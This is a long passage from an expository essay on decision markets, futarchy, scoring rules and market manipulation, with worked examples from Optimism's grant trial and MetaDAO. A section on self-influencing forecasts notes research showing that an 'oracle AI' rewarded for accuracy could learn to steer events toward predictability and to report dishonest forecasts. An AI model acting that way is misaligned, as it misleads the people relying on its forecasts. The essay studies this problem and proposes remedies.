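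Hanson has declined to say which kind of conditional is right for decisions, and argues only that traders and decision makers should use the same one. But the contract's terms determine which one traders have to use. If a contract settles whenever the chair sacks the chief executive, its fair price is P(A | B), the probability of the outcome given the sacking. Even a trader who believes in the causal theory will lose money if she prices it any other way.

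### What random choice costs

A trader whose bets stand in only one case in a thousand has very little reason to do research. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* answers that the sponsor can make the bets a thousand times larger. If he would normally spend $10,000 subsidising a market, he offers $10 million and gets it back 99.9% of the time, so his average cost is still $10,000. The paper suggests that an insurer could provide the $10 million for a fee of about $10,010.

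Commenters objected that somebody has to have the $10 million available. At 5% annual interest, setting it aside for a single day costs about $1,400, far more than the insurer's $10 margin. An insurer with thousands of such clients could hold much less than $10 million for each, since it would rarely have to pay more than a few at once. But traders also have to fund their bets, and they tend to want extra compensation for rare payouts.

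One commenter suggested a neater solution, similar to a scheme that Dynomight proposed in 2022. The sponsor runs a thousand markets on different questions and announces that he will cancel all but one, chosen at random. Traders can then use the same money in every market, since only one set of bets will stand. This could suit a foundation with a thousand grant applications, but a company choosing a chief executive has only one such decision to make, so it would need other companies to join it.

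The sponsor also has to act at random when the draw requires it. He can give a terrible option a smaller chance than the others, provided the market price doesn't affect that chance. The method works only if the decision-maker agrees to use it. For example, someone who wants to know how a lawsuit from Apple would turn out can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

### Is futarchy parasitic?

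In his remedies, Hanson assumes that information comes from outside the market and that careful timing can deal with it. A critic argued in 2026 that traders can create the bias themselves, and called futarchy "parasitic" on the organisations it governs.

His example is a plan to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Building it would make the country slightly poorer, but traders might believe a market would approve it only in good times. They would then pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the high price would get the bull approved. Similarly, a useful bailout could fail because people would see its approval as a sign of crisis.

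Suppose a contract pays $100 in a good economy and $50 in a bad one, each equally likely, and the bull lowers both payoffs by $2. If the market approved the bull in 80% of good economies and 20% of bad ones, the "approved" contract would be worth $88 and the "rejected" contract $60, a $28 gap in favor of approval even though the bull does $2 of harm.

But the critic's model assumes the link between approval and the economy without showing how trading would produce it. If the prices were $88 and $60, the market would approve the bull in every economy, so approval would no longer be evidence about the economy. The "approved" contract would then be worth only $73, and traders would have no reason to expect a worse economy without the bull.

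The belief could also survive in another way. Suppose nobody has special knowledge of the economy, and the "approved" contract trades at its proper price of $73. The "rejected" contract should trade at $75 but is stuck at $60 because people associate rejection with hard times. The market approves the bull and refunds every "rejected" bet, so nobody loses money on the mistake. A small trader who buys at $60 only gets her $60 back.

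A large trader could profit from correcting such a market, so the critic isn't quite right that there is nothing to exploit. If she could afford to buy everything offered up to $74, she would reverse the decision and own contracts worth $75 each that cost her perhaps $67 on average. She does risk buying from people who know about a coming recession. The bull could therefore be approved when large traders are absent or afraid of better-informed sellers. This weakness resembles the concert hall, where small traders couldn't move the price to the better fixed point, but it doesn't establish the critic's claim that such failures would be the normal result.

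The critic also argues that random choice can't help. He is right about one version, in which the organisation sometimes overrides the market at random but all the bets stand. If it tosses a coin in 5% of cases, the gap between the two contracts falls only from $28 to $26.50, so the bull still looks like a good idea.

He then considers letting bets stand only when the choice was random, and accepts that this should make prices causal. But he argues, mistakenly, that prices will become conditional again once officials act on them, because traders will take that into account. The exchange refunds the bets whenever officials act on the prices, so those cases can't affect what a contract is worth. The "approved" contract is worth $73 and the "rejected" one $75, even if everyone knows that officials follow the prices whenever the choice isn't random. His practical objections, that traders would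 earn little by correcting prices and that buying a decision would be cheap, are more serious.

His field evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran markets among its employees on whether particular car features would interest customers if Ford tested them in market research. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that features with high prices did roughly as well as expected, while those with low and middling prices did much worse than expected. The critic suggests that employees thought Ford would test a silly-sounding feature only if it had some hidden merit. But Ford also told Cowgill and Zitzewitz that it had never shown some of these features to customers, and that it may have refunded the bets on them instead of paying zero. Some of the apparent optimism could therefore be an error in the records.

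### Optimism's grant trial

In early 2025 Optimism, an organisation that runs a network of blockchains called the Superchain, tested whether a form of futarchy, using a decision market, could choose grants better than the human judges on its Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the council each selected five of the 23 candidate projects, and each selected project got a grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token.

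The grants were meant to increase "total value locked", the value of the assets that people deposit in a project's software. Forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits on the Superchain would grow over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June if it received a grant. They bet with play money on the platform Butter, and Optimism later rewarded them based on their total profit (weighted 25%) and percentage profit (75%) (*Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, 2025). The first results table was wrong because a script had read a profit of 790% as 7.9, and Optimism published a corrected table on 26 June.

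The market's picks grew more than the council's, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to a single outlier, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked just below its cutoff. If the council had ranked that project a place or so higher, the market might have had no lead. Because the result depends on one project out of 23, it is weak evidence for either method.

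The forecasts were far too high. A reply to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* put the predicted increase at about $239 million and the actual one at about $31 million. Some overestimation is normal when projects are chosen for having the highest of 23 uncertain forecasts, because those forecasts are likely to include the most inflated ones, but an error of almost eightfold is hard to explain that way alone. A participant quoted in *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* noticed that some projects with about $1 million in deposits had forecasts of fourfold growth within weeks, and complained that teams could easily coordinate to support their own projects. Participants also bet with play money, so they lost no real money when they were wrong.

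Even the $31 million may not be real growth. In the same reply, the writer asked for the results in euros and in ether, another cryptocurrency, because deposits held in other currencies gain value in dollars when the dollar falls. The dollar had fallen by about 10% against the euro since the trial began.

The comparison was also partly unfair to the council. A critic in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* objected that the council had to rank the projects by expected growth without seeing how they planned to use the money, although judging such plans is central to its work. The trial therefore compared two groups of forecasters.

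The main weakness was that forecasters had to predict how much a project would grow if it received a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. A project whose deposits would rise by $20 million anyway would rank above one that a grant would lift from zero to $10 million, even though the grant would achieve nothing for the first project. The charity director made the same mistake when she used one probability where she needed two. Markets on both cases would have let Optimism rank projects by the difference, subject to the selection bias described above.

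Optimism separately examined whether the grants had caused the growth, using a regression discontinuity, which compares candidates just above a cutoff with those just below it and assumes they are otherwise similar. With only 23 candidates and one outlier near the council's cutoff, this method provides very little evidence. Optimism could learn more by choosing ten good candidates and giving grants to five of them at random.

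### MetaDAO's binding votes

The forecasts in Optimism's trial could be compared with a later outcome. In MetaDAO's votes, someone who buys in the PASS market owns the token if the proposal passes, so the vote settles quickly and no official has to measure an outcome months later. However, the market records only the price at which people were willing to hold the token, which isn't a forecast that can be checked later.

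Averaging the price over the whole trading period makes a brief purchase less effective, but information can then arrive between the first prices and the decision. Hanson warns against this order. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer might exploit it under a similar rule with a 2% threshold.

In its example, the proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign. There is a 20% chance that a major exchange will join, which would make the campaign worth $1.2 million to token holders. Otherwise it is worth $100,000. On average the proposal loses token holders $280,000, which would lower the token's price by about 0.9%. But if traders expect the exchange's decision to come out before the vote ends, they expect the proposal to pass mainly when the exchange has joined. The PASS price can then be up to 2% higher than the FAIL price, enough to meet the threshold.

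If the news always arrives in time, this doesn't harm token holders, because the vote will approve only the good version. As in the game with the daily draw, the danger is that the news might not arrive before the close, and the high price can then get an unexamined proposal approved. According to the post, this effect limits itself, because every bad version that passes lowers the value of PASS contracts, but it doesn't disappear. The post recommends rejecting proposals that hide important details and letting bets stand only when the choice was random.

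Selection bias can also protect an organisation. A commenter on the same post recalled someone asking Kleros, another crypto organisation, to hire him at an inflated salary. The salary might have cost token holders 1% or 2%, but the commenter said he would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because passing it would mean Kleros now hired for political reasons. A reply pointed out that this was decision selection bias if the vote only revealed a weakness that Kleros already had. In that case, the bias would have helped to defeat a bad proposal by exaggerating its cost.

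The history of MetaDAO's votes can't show how often they were right, because nobody sees what the token would have been worth had a vote gone the other way. Hanson's random rejections of approved proposals would provide a comparison, but slowly. Suppose a token's price typically moves by 30% in the month after a vote, and MetaDAO wants to know whether its approved proposals add 3%. Measuring the effect to within about 1.5 points would take about 400 random rejections, or 8,000 approved proposals if 5% are rejected at random. If the price typically moves by 5% in a day, measuring the one-day effect equally precisely would take only about 220 approved proposals, but the price a day later mostly reflects the opinions of the same traders who decided the vote.

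## Paying for honest forecasts when the forecast affects events

A trader in a decision market may profit from getting the worse action chosen, because the market pays only for forecasts about the action the decision maker takes. This holds even if the decision maker knows nothing that traders don't and no news will arrive before she decides, which together rule out selection bias.

### When the highest price wins

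The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 for the rule that picks the action with the highest price. Say a company will launch one of two products, and a contract on each pays $1 if the product succeeds. The company launches the product with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. Product A trades at 55 cents and product B at 10. The last trader before the close knows that A has a 60% chance of succeeding and B a 50% chance.

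If she corrects A to 60%, the company launches A. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, she then expects to earn b times

0.6 log(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 log(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.005.

If she leaves A alone and pushes B to 56%, the company launches B, and she expects b times

0.5 log(0.56/0.10) + 0.5 log(0.44/0.90) ≈ 0.50.

With b at $100, she is choosing between 51 cents and about $50. To get the $50, she lowers the product's chance of success from 60% to 50%. If a successful product is worth $1 million to the company, that costs the company $100,000 on average.

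Raising B to its correct price of 50 cents would earn her nothing, because A would still be ahead and the company would refund her. So she keeps buying. The contracts she buys between 50 and 56 cents together lose her about 73 cents on average, but they prevent a refund on her other 220 contracts, which cost only 27 cents each. The previous section's argument that traders should stop just short of making a bad action win therefore holds for someone who starts buying at 49 cents, but not for someone who has already bought a large position cheaply.

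She can even avoid the 73-cent loss by buying B only up to 50 cents and selling A down to 49. The company will cancel the bets on A, so she loses nothing by pretending that A is worse than it is.

The same incentive can suppress bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a two in three chance of making a profit and wind a two in five chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one in three chance. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she reports her belief about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic rule for correcting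 the solar forecast.

Other traders might undo this if the market stayed open, though not necessarily at once. Suppose a second trader who knows the true chances finds A at 55 cents and B at 56. She would expect to make 51 cents by raising A to 60, but 73 cents by lowering B to 50 and A to 49, so she would leave B ahead. A third trader with the same knowledge could then expect to make $2.43 by raising A to 60, and the company would launch A. With A at 60 and B at 50, nobody who knows the true chances could expect to gain by changing either price.

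The danger is greatest when the losing action is badly underpriced. If A is at 60 cents and B is still at 10, nobody earns anything by correcting B's price unless the company launches B, so whoever trades last can still make a profit of about $49.

This need not ruin every decision. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated three forecasters who learned from their rewards under the highest-price rule. The first to report earned much more than it would have under a rule that chooses partly at random, but the decisions were about equally good under both rules. The test was narrow, with three programs learning one simple game, and *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem in general.

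### Giving every action a chance

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to give every action some chance of being chosen, and to divide the payment by that chance. If the company launches a product with probability φ, and an ordinary proper scoring rule would pay s for a forecast about it, the company pays s/φ when it launches the product and nothing otherwise. The forecaster's average payment is

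φ × s/φ = s,

which doesn't depend on φ. She therefore has no reason to care which product the company launches.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If he gives every question some chance of being picked, and divides the mark by that chance, a student's grade is on average the same as if he had graded them all. Students then have no reason to neglect the questions he rarely picks.

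Suppose the company launches the higher-priced product 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If the trader corrects B from 10% to 50%, A stays ahead, so her trade on B pays out only 1% of the time, but now at 100 times the usual amount. That earns her $51 on average. Correcting A earns her another 51 cents. Pushing B further, to 56%, would reduce her average profit by 73 cents.

No payment formula can give traders honest incentives without this randomness, for the same reason as in Dynomight's proof about refunded bets. If the company would never launch B after certain final forecasts, it can't give honest incentives to two traders who disagree only about B. There are a few exceptions for a single expert, but they are isolated, meaning that arbitrarily close to any forecast that rules out an action, there is another that gives every action a chance.

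Dividing by the chance also fixes the two-coin game from the previous section. Traders overpaid for coin B because they expected a refund if it turned out always to land tails. If the organiser still flipped an always-tails B 1% of the time, and multiplied traders' losses by a hundred when he did, they could no longer ignore that possibility. B's fair price before the reveal would then be 59 cents, matching its true 59% chance of landing heads.

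The random choice itself costs the company only $1,000 on average, because launching B one time in a hundred lowers the company's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected harm would be much greater if B were a drug that might kill people, and the method requires some chance of choosing even the worst option.

The company doesn't have to announce the exact chances beforehand. It can set them after seeing the final forecasts, as long as traders believe that none will be zero. But by then it has the information it wanted, and it would do better to launch A and skip the draw. Chen and colleagues admit that the promise to hold the draw may not be credible. If traders expect the company to break it, their old incentives return.

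The payments are also uneven. For her correction of B, the trader gets nothing 99% of the time. Otherwise, she is equally likely to win $16,094 or lose $5,878. Her average gain is $51, but she must be able to cover that loss. If the company lowered B's chance to 0.1%, both amounts would be ten times as large and the average would still be $51. The proof assumes that she is risk-neutral. A more cautious trader might well leave B at 10 cents, and the company would not learn what she knew.

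The sponsor's largest possible loss also grows without limit as the chance of choosing any one action approaches zero, as Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. They suggest choosing the best action as often as the budget allows. In the example, the payment if B succeeds is $160.94 divided by the chance of launching B, so a company that can pay at most $10,000 for the trader's correction of B must launch B at least 1.6% of the time. With a larger budget, the company could launch B less often and still pay the same amount on average.

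Even then, as in an ordinary prediction market, the method makes a trader honest only if she treats each forecast as her last. Some theory shows that ordinary markets eventually gather everyone's information even when traders plan ahead. Chen and colleagues note that this result carries over to their method if what traders know about one action tells them nothing about the others, but they leave the general case open. That case is the usual one, because a company's products often share customers and suppliers.

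### Using contracts instead of scores

Most traders would rather buy contracts than submit probabilities and receive scores. Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version for them in which a contract on B pays 1/φ dollars if the company launches B and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Here φ is the probability that the company launches B, so if that probability is 1%, a winning contract pays $100. Unlike in Hanson's decision markets, traders get no refund if the company doesn't launch B.

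The average profit is the same as with scores, but the risks are different. The trader spends $58.78 on about 220 contracts to move B's price from 10 to 50 cents.

| Result for B | Chance | Profit with scores | Profit with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not launched | 99% | $0 | −$59 |
| Launched and succeeds | 0.5% | $16,094 | $21,913 |
| Launched and fails | 0.5% | −$5,878 | −$59 |

Both columns average $51. With contracts, she can't lose more than she paid, so the exchange doesn't have to check whether she could cover a loss of thousands of dollars. But the purchase resembles a lottery ticket, because she loses her money 99.5% of the time.

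People could also use the market as a lottery. Someone who buys one "succeeds" and one "fails" contract on B pays $1 in total and leaves the price unchanged. She gets $100 if the company launches B, whether or not B succeeds. A gambler who spends $10,000 this way could leave the sponsor owing $1 million, so the sponsor can't work out its largest possible loss in advance.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that insurers could take the other side of such pairs, collecting a dollar each time and paying $100 in the rare cases when the company launches B. Alternatively, the sponsor could allow traders only to sell contracts to it. That would limit the sponsor's loss, but traders who were wrong would owe large sums, so they, like the insurers, would need to be able to cover a hundredfold payout.

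### Forecasting a test instead of the outcome

The company could avoid random choices by scoring forecasts against something other than the success of the product it launched. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest using a private signal, such as the result of a consumer test that the company keeps secret until trading ends. The company pays experts according to how accurately they forecast the test result. It can then always launch the better product, because its choice doesn't affect their pay.

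In their simulations, the signal is positive two-thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one-third of the time for one that would fail. An expert who gives a product a success chance of q should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability

⅓ + q/3.

That is 53.3% for A and 50% for B. The company can reverse the formula to recover 60% and 50%, but the ten-point difference between the products has shrunk to 3.3 points, so small errors in the forecasts matter three times as much.

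In the simulations, the forecasters and the company were learning programs that received separate, equally reliable signals. Wang and Pfeiffer report that the programs eventually performed about as well as a statistical model with access to all the forecasters' information.

A company with no test of its own could give one expert a share of its profits and use her private assessment instead. Or it could ask two experts for their assessments and reward them for agreeing, while penalizing those who give the same answer on every task. These experts must not collude with each other or with the forecasters.

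All three schemes reward experts only for knowledge that helps them predict the signal. Someone who knows that B's only supplier is about to go bankrupt has valuable information about B's success. But if the consumer test measures only whether people like B, that information doesn't help predict the test's result.

### Paying for a recommendation

If the company needs advice from only one expert, it can offer her a share of the profit. If her share is 1% of the $1 million profit, she expects $6,000 if she recommends A and $5,000 if she recommends B, so she recommends A. The company can always follow her advice. She also has a reason to do research, since finding a product that is one percentage point more likely to succeed raises her expected payment by $100.

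A company that also wants to know how likely its product is to succeed has to choose the payment formula carefully. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, an honest expert earns an average of 0.52 for a product with a 60% chance of success, 0.50 for one with a 50% chance, and 0.905 for one with a 5% chance, because its failure is easy to predict. If the company launches whichever product she recommends, she earns the most by recommending the one most likely to fail.

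Chen and colleagues show how to avoid this by choosing a formula that ranks actions in the same order as the decision maker does. One that fits their conditions pays an expert who forecasts success with probability p

2p − p² if the product succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

If she honestly reports a chance of q, she earns q² on average. That is 0.36 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.0025 for the hopeless product, so she earns the most by recommending A and reporting 60%. Such formulas exist for anyone who wants to maximise the expected value of the outcome.

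Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies the same arrangement, in which an expert recommends an action, forecasts its results and is paid according to what happens. The expert has no incentive to reveal much about the actions she doesn't recommend. If she recommends A over B, a company that has to explain to its shareholders why it rejected B would learn only that she considered A better.

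The main limitation is that this works for only one expert. If an engineer knows whether A can be built and a salesman knows whether anyone wants it, the company needs to combine their knowledge and pay each for his contribution. Chen and colleagues left open how to do this. Decision markets are meant to do it, so the random choice may be worth accepting when knowledge is spread across many people.

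### When a forecast changes its own event

A company can choose its product at random, but a forecaster whose readers react to a published number can't make them react at random. In the first town with a swimming pool, people help more when success looks likely, and the pool's chance of reopening is

r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The only forecast that stays correct after people react is 40%. Suppose the local paper hires a forecaster and deducts the squared error from her pay. If she forecasts p, her average deduction is

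r(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − r(p))p² = 0.20 + 0.1p.

She therefore does best to forecast 0%. The pool then has a 20% chance of reopening, half what it would have had with an honest forecast.

The average squared error has two parts: (p − r)², which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and r(1 − r), which measures how unpredictable the event is. For an honest forecast of 40%, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.24. For a forecast of 0%, they are 0.04 and 0.16. The forecaster therefore lowers her total error from 0.24 to 0.20 by giving a less accurate forecast that makes the event easier to predict.

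In the second town, people relax when the pool looks safe, and r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The same payment leads her to report 42.5%, although the actual chance is then 38.75%. She can make the pool's failure more predictable only by raising her forecast that it will reopen, which widens the gap between the forecast and the actual chance, so a large exaggeration would reduce her expected payment.

Switching to the logarithmic rule helps in the first town, but not enough. Under that rule, the penalty is unlimited if an event the forecaster called impossible happens, so she would report about 18%, while the pool would have a 29% chance.

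Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. They are partly concerned with "oracle AI", a proposed type of system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Rewarding accuracy, which its designers might hope would make it harmless, could teach it to influence events to make them more predictable. Language model training already uses a form of the logarithmic scoring rule.

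They explain that a forecaster who moves slightly away from an honest forecast incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the error, but gains an amount proportional to the error itself by making the event more predictable. For a small enough error, the gain is larger than the penalty. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster with some influence therefore has a reason to misreport unless the honest forecast is exactly 50%. They also prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

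Small amounts of influence can matter when the event is unlikely. If r is a straight line with a slope s below one half, the forecaster's best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

r(p) − p = s(½ − p),

unless that would require a probability below zero or above one. The table uses a slope of 0.14, about what Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment implied for polls on policies.

| Honest forecast | Best-paid forecast | Actual chance |
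|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 38.1% | 39.7% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 0% | 4.3% |

The misreport in the second row would matter to hardly anyone. In the fourth row, someone using a farmer-style threshold of 8% would make the wrong decision, even though publishing the forecast changed the event's chance by only about one percentage point.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for two outcomes and straight-line responses with slopes from 0 to 0.5, the largest possible error is half the slope. At a slope of 0.5, a forecast could be 25 percentage points away from the actual chance.

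They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and their program found the best forecast for 948 of them within the time limit. The straight-line distance between the best forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the error of a forecast that is 7 percentage points too high for one outcome, 7 too low for another and correct for the rest. The best forecast was on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. These averages don't estimate how wrong a real forecaster would be, because the responses were randomly generated and many were stronger than any in the experiments on voters.

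### Formulas that limit the error

For yes-or-no events, a sponsor can make the best forecast as close to honest as he likes if he knows an upper limit on how strongly people react. Oesterheld and colleagues do this by making the penalty for a given error grow exponentially with the forecast. Write G(p) for what an honest forecaster would earn on average if the event's probability were p. For a smooth response and a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the best report satisfies

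p − r(p) = r′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where r′ is the slope of the response and G′ and G″ are the first and second derivatives of G. If G is proportional to e^(Kp), the last fraction is 1/K. With K = 10, the forecaster in the first town reports 50% and the pool has a 45% chance. With K = 50, she reports 42% and it has a 41% chance.

To achieve this accuracy, the rule has to penalize some errors far more than others. With K = 50, a small error near 60% costs her about 150 times as much as the same error near 50%, and about 22,000 times as much as one near 40%. A human expert might lose a few cents at one probability and thousands of dollars at another. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to be accurate only at the probabilities where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

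These rules also favour one self-consistent forecast over another. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once depositors have reacted. A forecaster paid under the rule above earns most when the event is likely, so she would put the probability of a run close to 90% and thereby cause one. Replacing e^(Kp) with e^(−Kp) would make her prefer 10%. The sponsor can use this to his advantage only if he knows which outcome he wants before he asks for the forecast.

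With three or more outcomes, such as a bill that may pass, fail or be withdrawn, no proper scoring rule can give this guarantee. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any such rule, some response within the allowed limit makes the forecaster's best report wrong. When people's reactions are weak, the error is at least proportional to the strength of those reactions. So a sponsor who can't improve the payment formula might still reduce the error by showing the forecast to fewer people. Chan had already applied scoring rules to forecasts that influence events in 2022, but only for yes-or-no events and particular kinds of response.

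### Forecasters who can't gain from their influence

Another approach is to make the forecaster's pay independent of how her forecast changes the event. The paper could keep one forecast in twenty sealed, pay her only for those, and multiply the payment by twenty. A sealed forecast can't affect how many people help with the pool, so she has no reason to exaggerate. In much of the earlier work on AI oracles, researchers similarly asked the system about a world its answer couldn't influence.

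But her forecast then describes what would happen if it weren't published. If the pool would have a 30% chance without a published forecast, she reports 30%, and the chance rises to 35% when the paper publishes it. A reader who wants the pool's actual chance gets a number 5 points too low. A city council deciding whether to publish forecasts at all might prefer the 30% figure, since it gives the pool's chance if nobody sees a forecast.

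A forecaster could also treat the event's chance as fixed while she decides what to report. In the first town, her forecasts would then approach 40% round by round, as the local paper's corrections did. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any forecast she would not want to change under this procedure is self-consistent. If there are several such forecasts, the one she reaches depends on her first forecast, not on which earns her the most.

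Designers can train an AI system to ignore how its forecasts affect events by using outcomes that have already happened and leaving the forecasts' effect on them out of the training signal. This is harder to arrange with a person, who can hardly be expected to ignore her influence on an event when she knows about it and her pay depends on the result.

Rubi Hudson, one of the authors of the work with Oesterheld, has proposed making forecasters compete. Each receives her own score minus her rival's, so one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose two forecasters in the first town report x₁ and x₂, and the paper publishes the average, p. Under the quadratic rule, the first forecaster's average payment is

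(x₂ − r)² − (x₁ − r)² = 2(x₁ − x₂)(r(p) − p).

The r(1 − r) term, which measures the event's unpredictability, cancels out because it affects both scores equally. If both report 0%, the pool has a 20% chance, and either could gain by reporting a higher number. This remains true until both report 40%, when neither can gain by changing their report.

The company choosing between A and B can apply the same idea by asking two equally informed experts about both products, launching the product with the highest forecast from either expert, and paying each expert her own score minus the other's. If one expert carelessly left B at 10%, the other could claim that B had a 61% chance, get the company to launch it, and profit from her rival's larger error. Each expert therefore has a reason to avoid large errors even about the product she expects the company to reject. Neither can gain by lying if the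 other is honest.

The experts need to know the same things. If only one knows that B has a 50% chance, she is in the same position as the last trader in the product market and may prefer B to be launched. Two equally informed experts also earn nothing from each other on average, so the company has to pay them a fee or they won't do the work. With two such experts, the company could more simply pay one for a recommendation and the other for a forecast of what will happen if it follows the recommendation.

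### Small traders and dominant ones

In the simplified market described earlier, the price is the average of all forecasts, weighted by each trader's share. Small traders barely move the price, so they forecast almost honestly. A trader with a large share moves it more, so their incentives are closer to those of the newspaper's lone forecaster.

Suppose one trader in the first town has a large share, everyone else is small, and all of them receive quadratic scores.

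| Large trader's share | Her forecast | Market price | Pool's actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| 50% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |

A trader with a tenth of the market does almost no harm here. With four-fifths of it, she makes the price badly wrong and cuts the pool's chance by more than 11 points. In every row that includes small traders, they still forecast the actual chance correctly, but they have too little weight to correct the price.

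Traders on a market that works as a chain of forecasts receive the improvement over the previous price, like Hudson's competing forecasters. That removes the reward for making the event predictable, but the last trader can still gain if people react strongly enough. Suppose the price is already at its self-consistent value and she moves it by d. If r is a straight line with slope s, her average profit under the quadratic rule is b times

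(2s − 1)d².

A trader who moves the price away from a correct one gains if the slope of r(p), the event's chance when the price is p, is above one half, and loses if it is below. With r(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p, the slope is 0.9 and a contract at 40 cents is correctly priced. If she pushes the price to $1 and people act on it, the event's chance rises to 94%. Her forecast is then off by 6 percentage points, while the 40% forecast she replaced is 54 points from the new chance.

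If others can trade before people react, they have a reason to sell at $1 a contract worth 94 cents, and to keep selling as its value falls with the price. Their selling brings the price back towards 40 cents. Competition protects the forecast when informed traders have enough money and time to trade against a large order. When a market closes at a known minute and its final price goes straight into a decision or onto a front page, they have no time to trade against the last large order.

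## Traders who manipulate the price or the outcome

Traders can abuse a prediction market in two ways. In price manipulation, a trader moves the price to influence people who rely on it. She expects to lose money on her bets, but the decision she wants is worth more to her than the loss. In outcome manipulation, a trader bets on an event and then changes the event, or the official record of it, so that her bet wins. She profits from the market, but she may have to pay a bribe or risk prison to do so.

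### Buying a decision

Suppose a city will hire a firm to build a tram line if a contract on the line opening on time closes at 60 cents or more. The exchange refunds all bets if the city doesn't hire the firm. The work is worth $1 million to the firm, but traders who have studied its plans think the line has only a 50% chance of opening on time.

The firm can hold the price at 60 cents by buying every contract offered at that price. It overpays by 10 cents on each contract, so if other traders sell it 500,000 contracts, it loses $50,000 on average to secure work worth $1 million. If it fails to hold the price, it gets its money back.

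The sellers collect the $50,000, so they have a reason to resist. But they would have to sell 10 million contracts to make the scheme unprofitable, and since each sale puts 40 cents at risk, they would need a combined $4 million.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* discusses several reasons why traders in organisations like MetaDAO might not put up enough money to counter a manipulator. In one example, a proposer wants $1 million for useless consulting and has to overpay by 4 cents for every token he buys in the PASS market. He loses money only if people sell him more than 25 million tokens. If only existing holders can sell, many may tolerate a slightly harmful proposal rather than give up their tokens. Letting other people bet against the proposal would help, but they also need money they are willing to risk.

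A vague proposal can deter sceptics from trading. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a proposal with confidential terms is bad. Selling a million PASS tokens would make her $26,000 if the proposal is bad and lose her $60,000 if it is good. Her expected loss is $8,400, so she stays out even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

The proposer can also limit his trading losses by doing the job he proposed. Say he asks for $300,000 to do a job that would cost him $180,000. If people sell him 4 million tokens at 3 cents above their value without the job, he loses $120,000 by not doing it. That is less than the job would cost, so he takes the money and does nothing. If they sell him 10 million, doing nothing would lose him $300,000, so he does the job, and the tokens are then worth what he paid.

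### How a manipulator can attract informed traders

Hanson argues that a price manipulator ends up paying other people to find out the truth. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price near a target that other traders don't know. If other traders expect him to push the price up by 5 cents on average, they subtract 5 cents, so his average target has no effect. Only the unpredictable part of his trading moves the price, and it gives informed traders more bad orders to profit from.

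The model adapts one by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's version, a single informed trader earns an average of

½ × σᵥ × σᵤ,

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the contract's value before anyone does research, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. Suppose σᵥ is 20 cents and σᵤ is 1,000 contracts. Research then earns $100, and if it costs $150, nobody does it. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise σᵤ to 3,000 contracts, research earns $300 and somebody has a reason to do it.

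The extra noise doesn't by itself change how accurate the price is in Kyle's model, because the informed trader bets more heavily when there is more noise to hide her trades. Accuracy improves only if someone new becomes informed, which requires time to do research, money to bet, and some idea that a manipulator may be present. The tram firm could leave traders no time for research by placing its order in the last minute.

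### Why the experiments disagree

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half knew the second, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned extra money if the price was high. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders expected the biased orders and discounted them, and the price remained as accurate as before.

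A much larger field experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), reached a less comforting conclusion. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, into three groups. They bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, bought enough "no" contracts to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. Because the groups were random, any lasting difference in average prices came from their bets.

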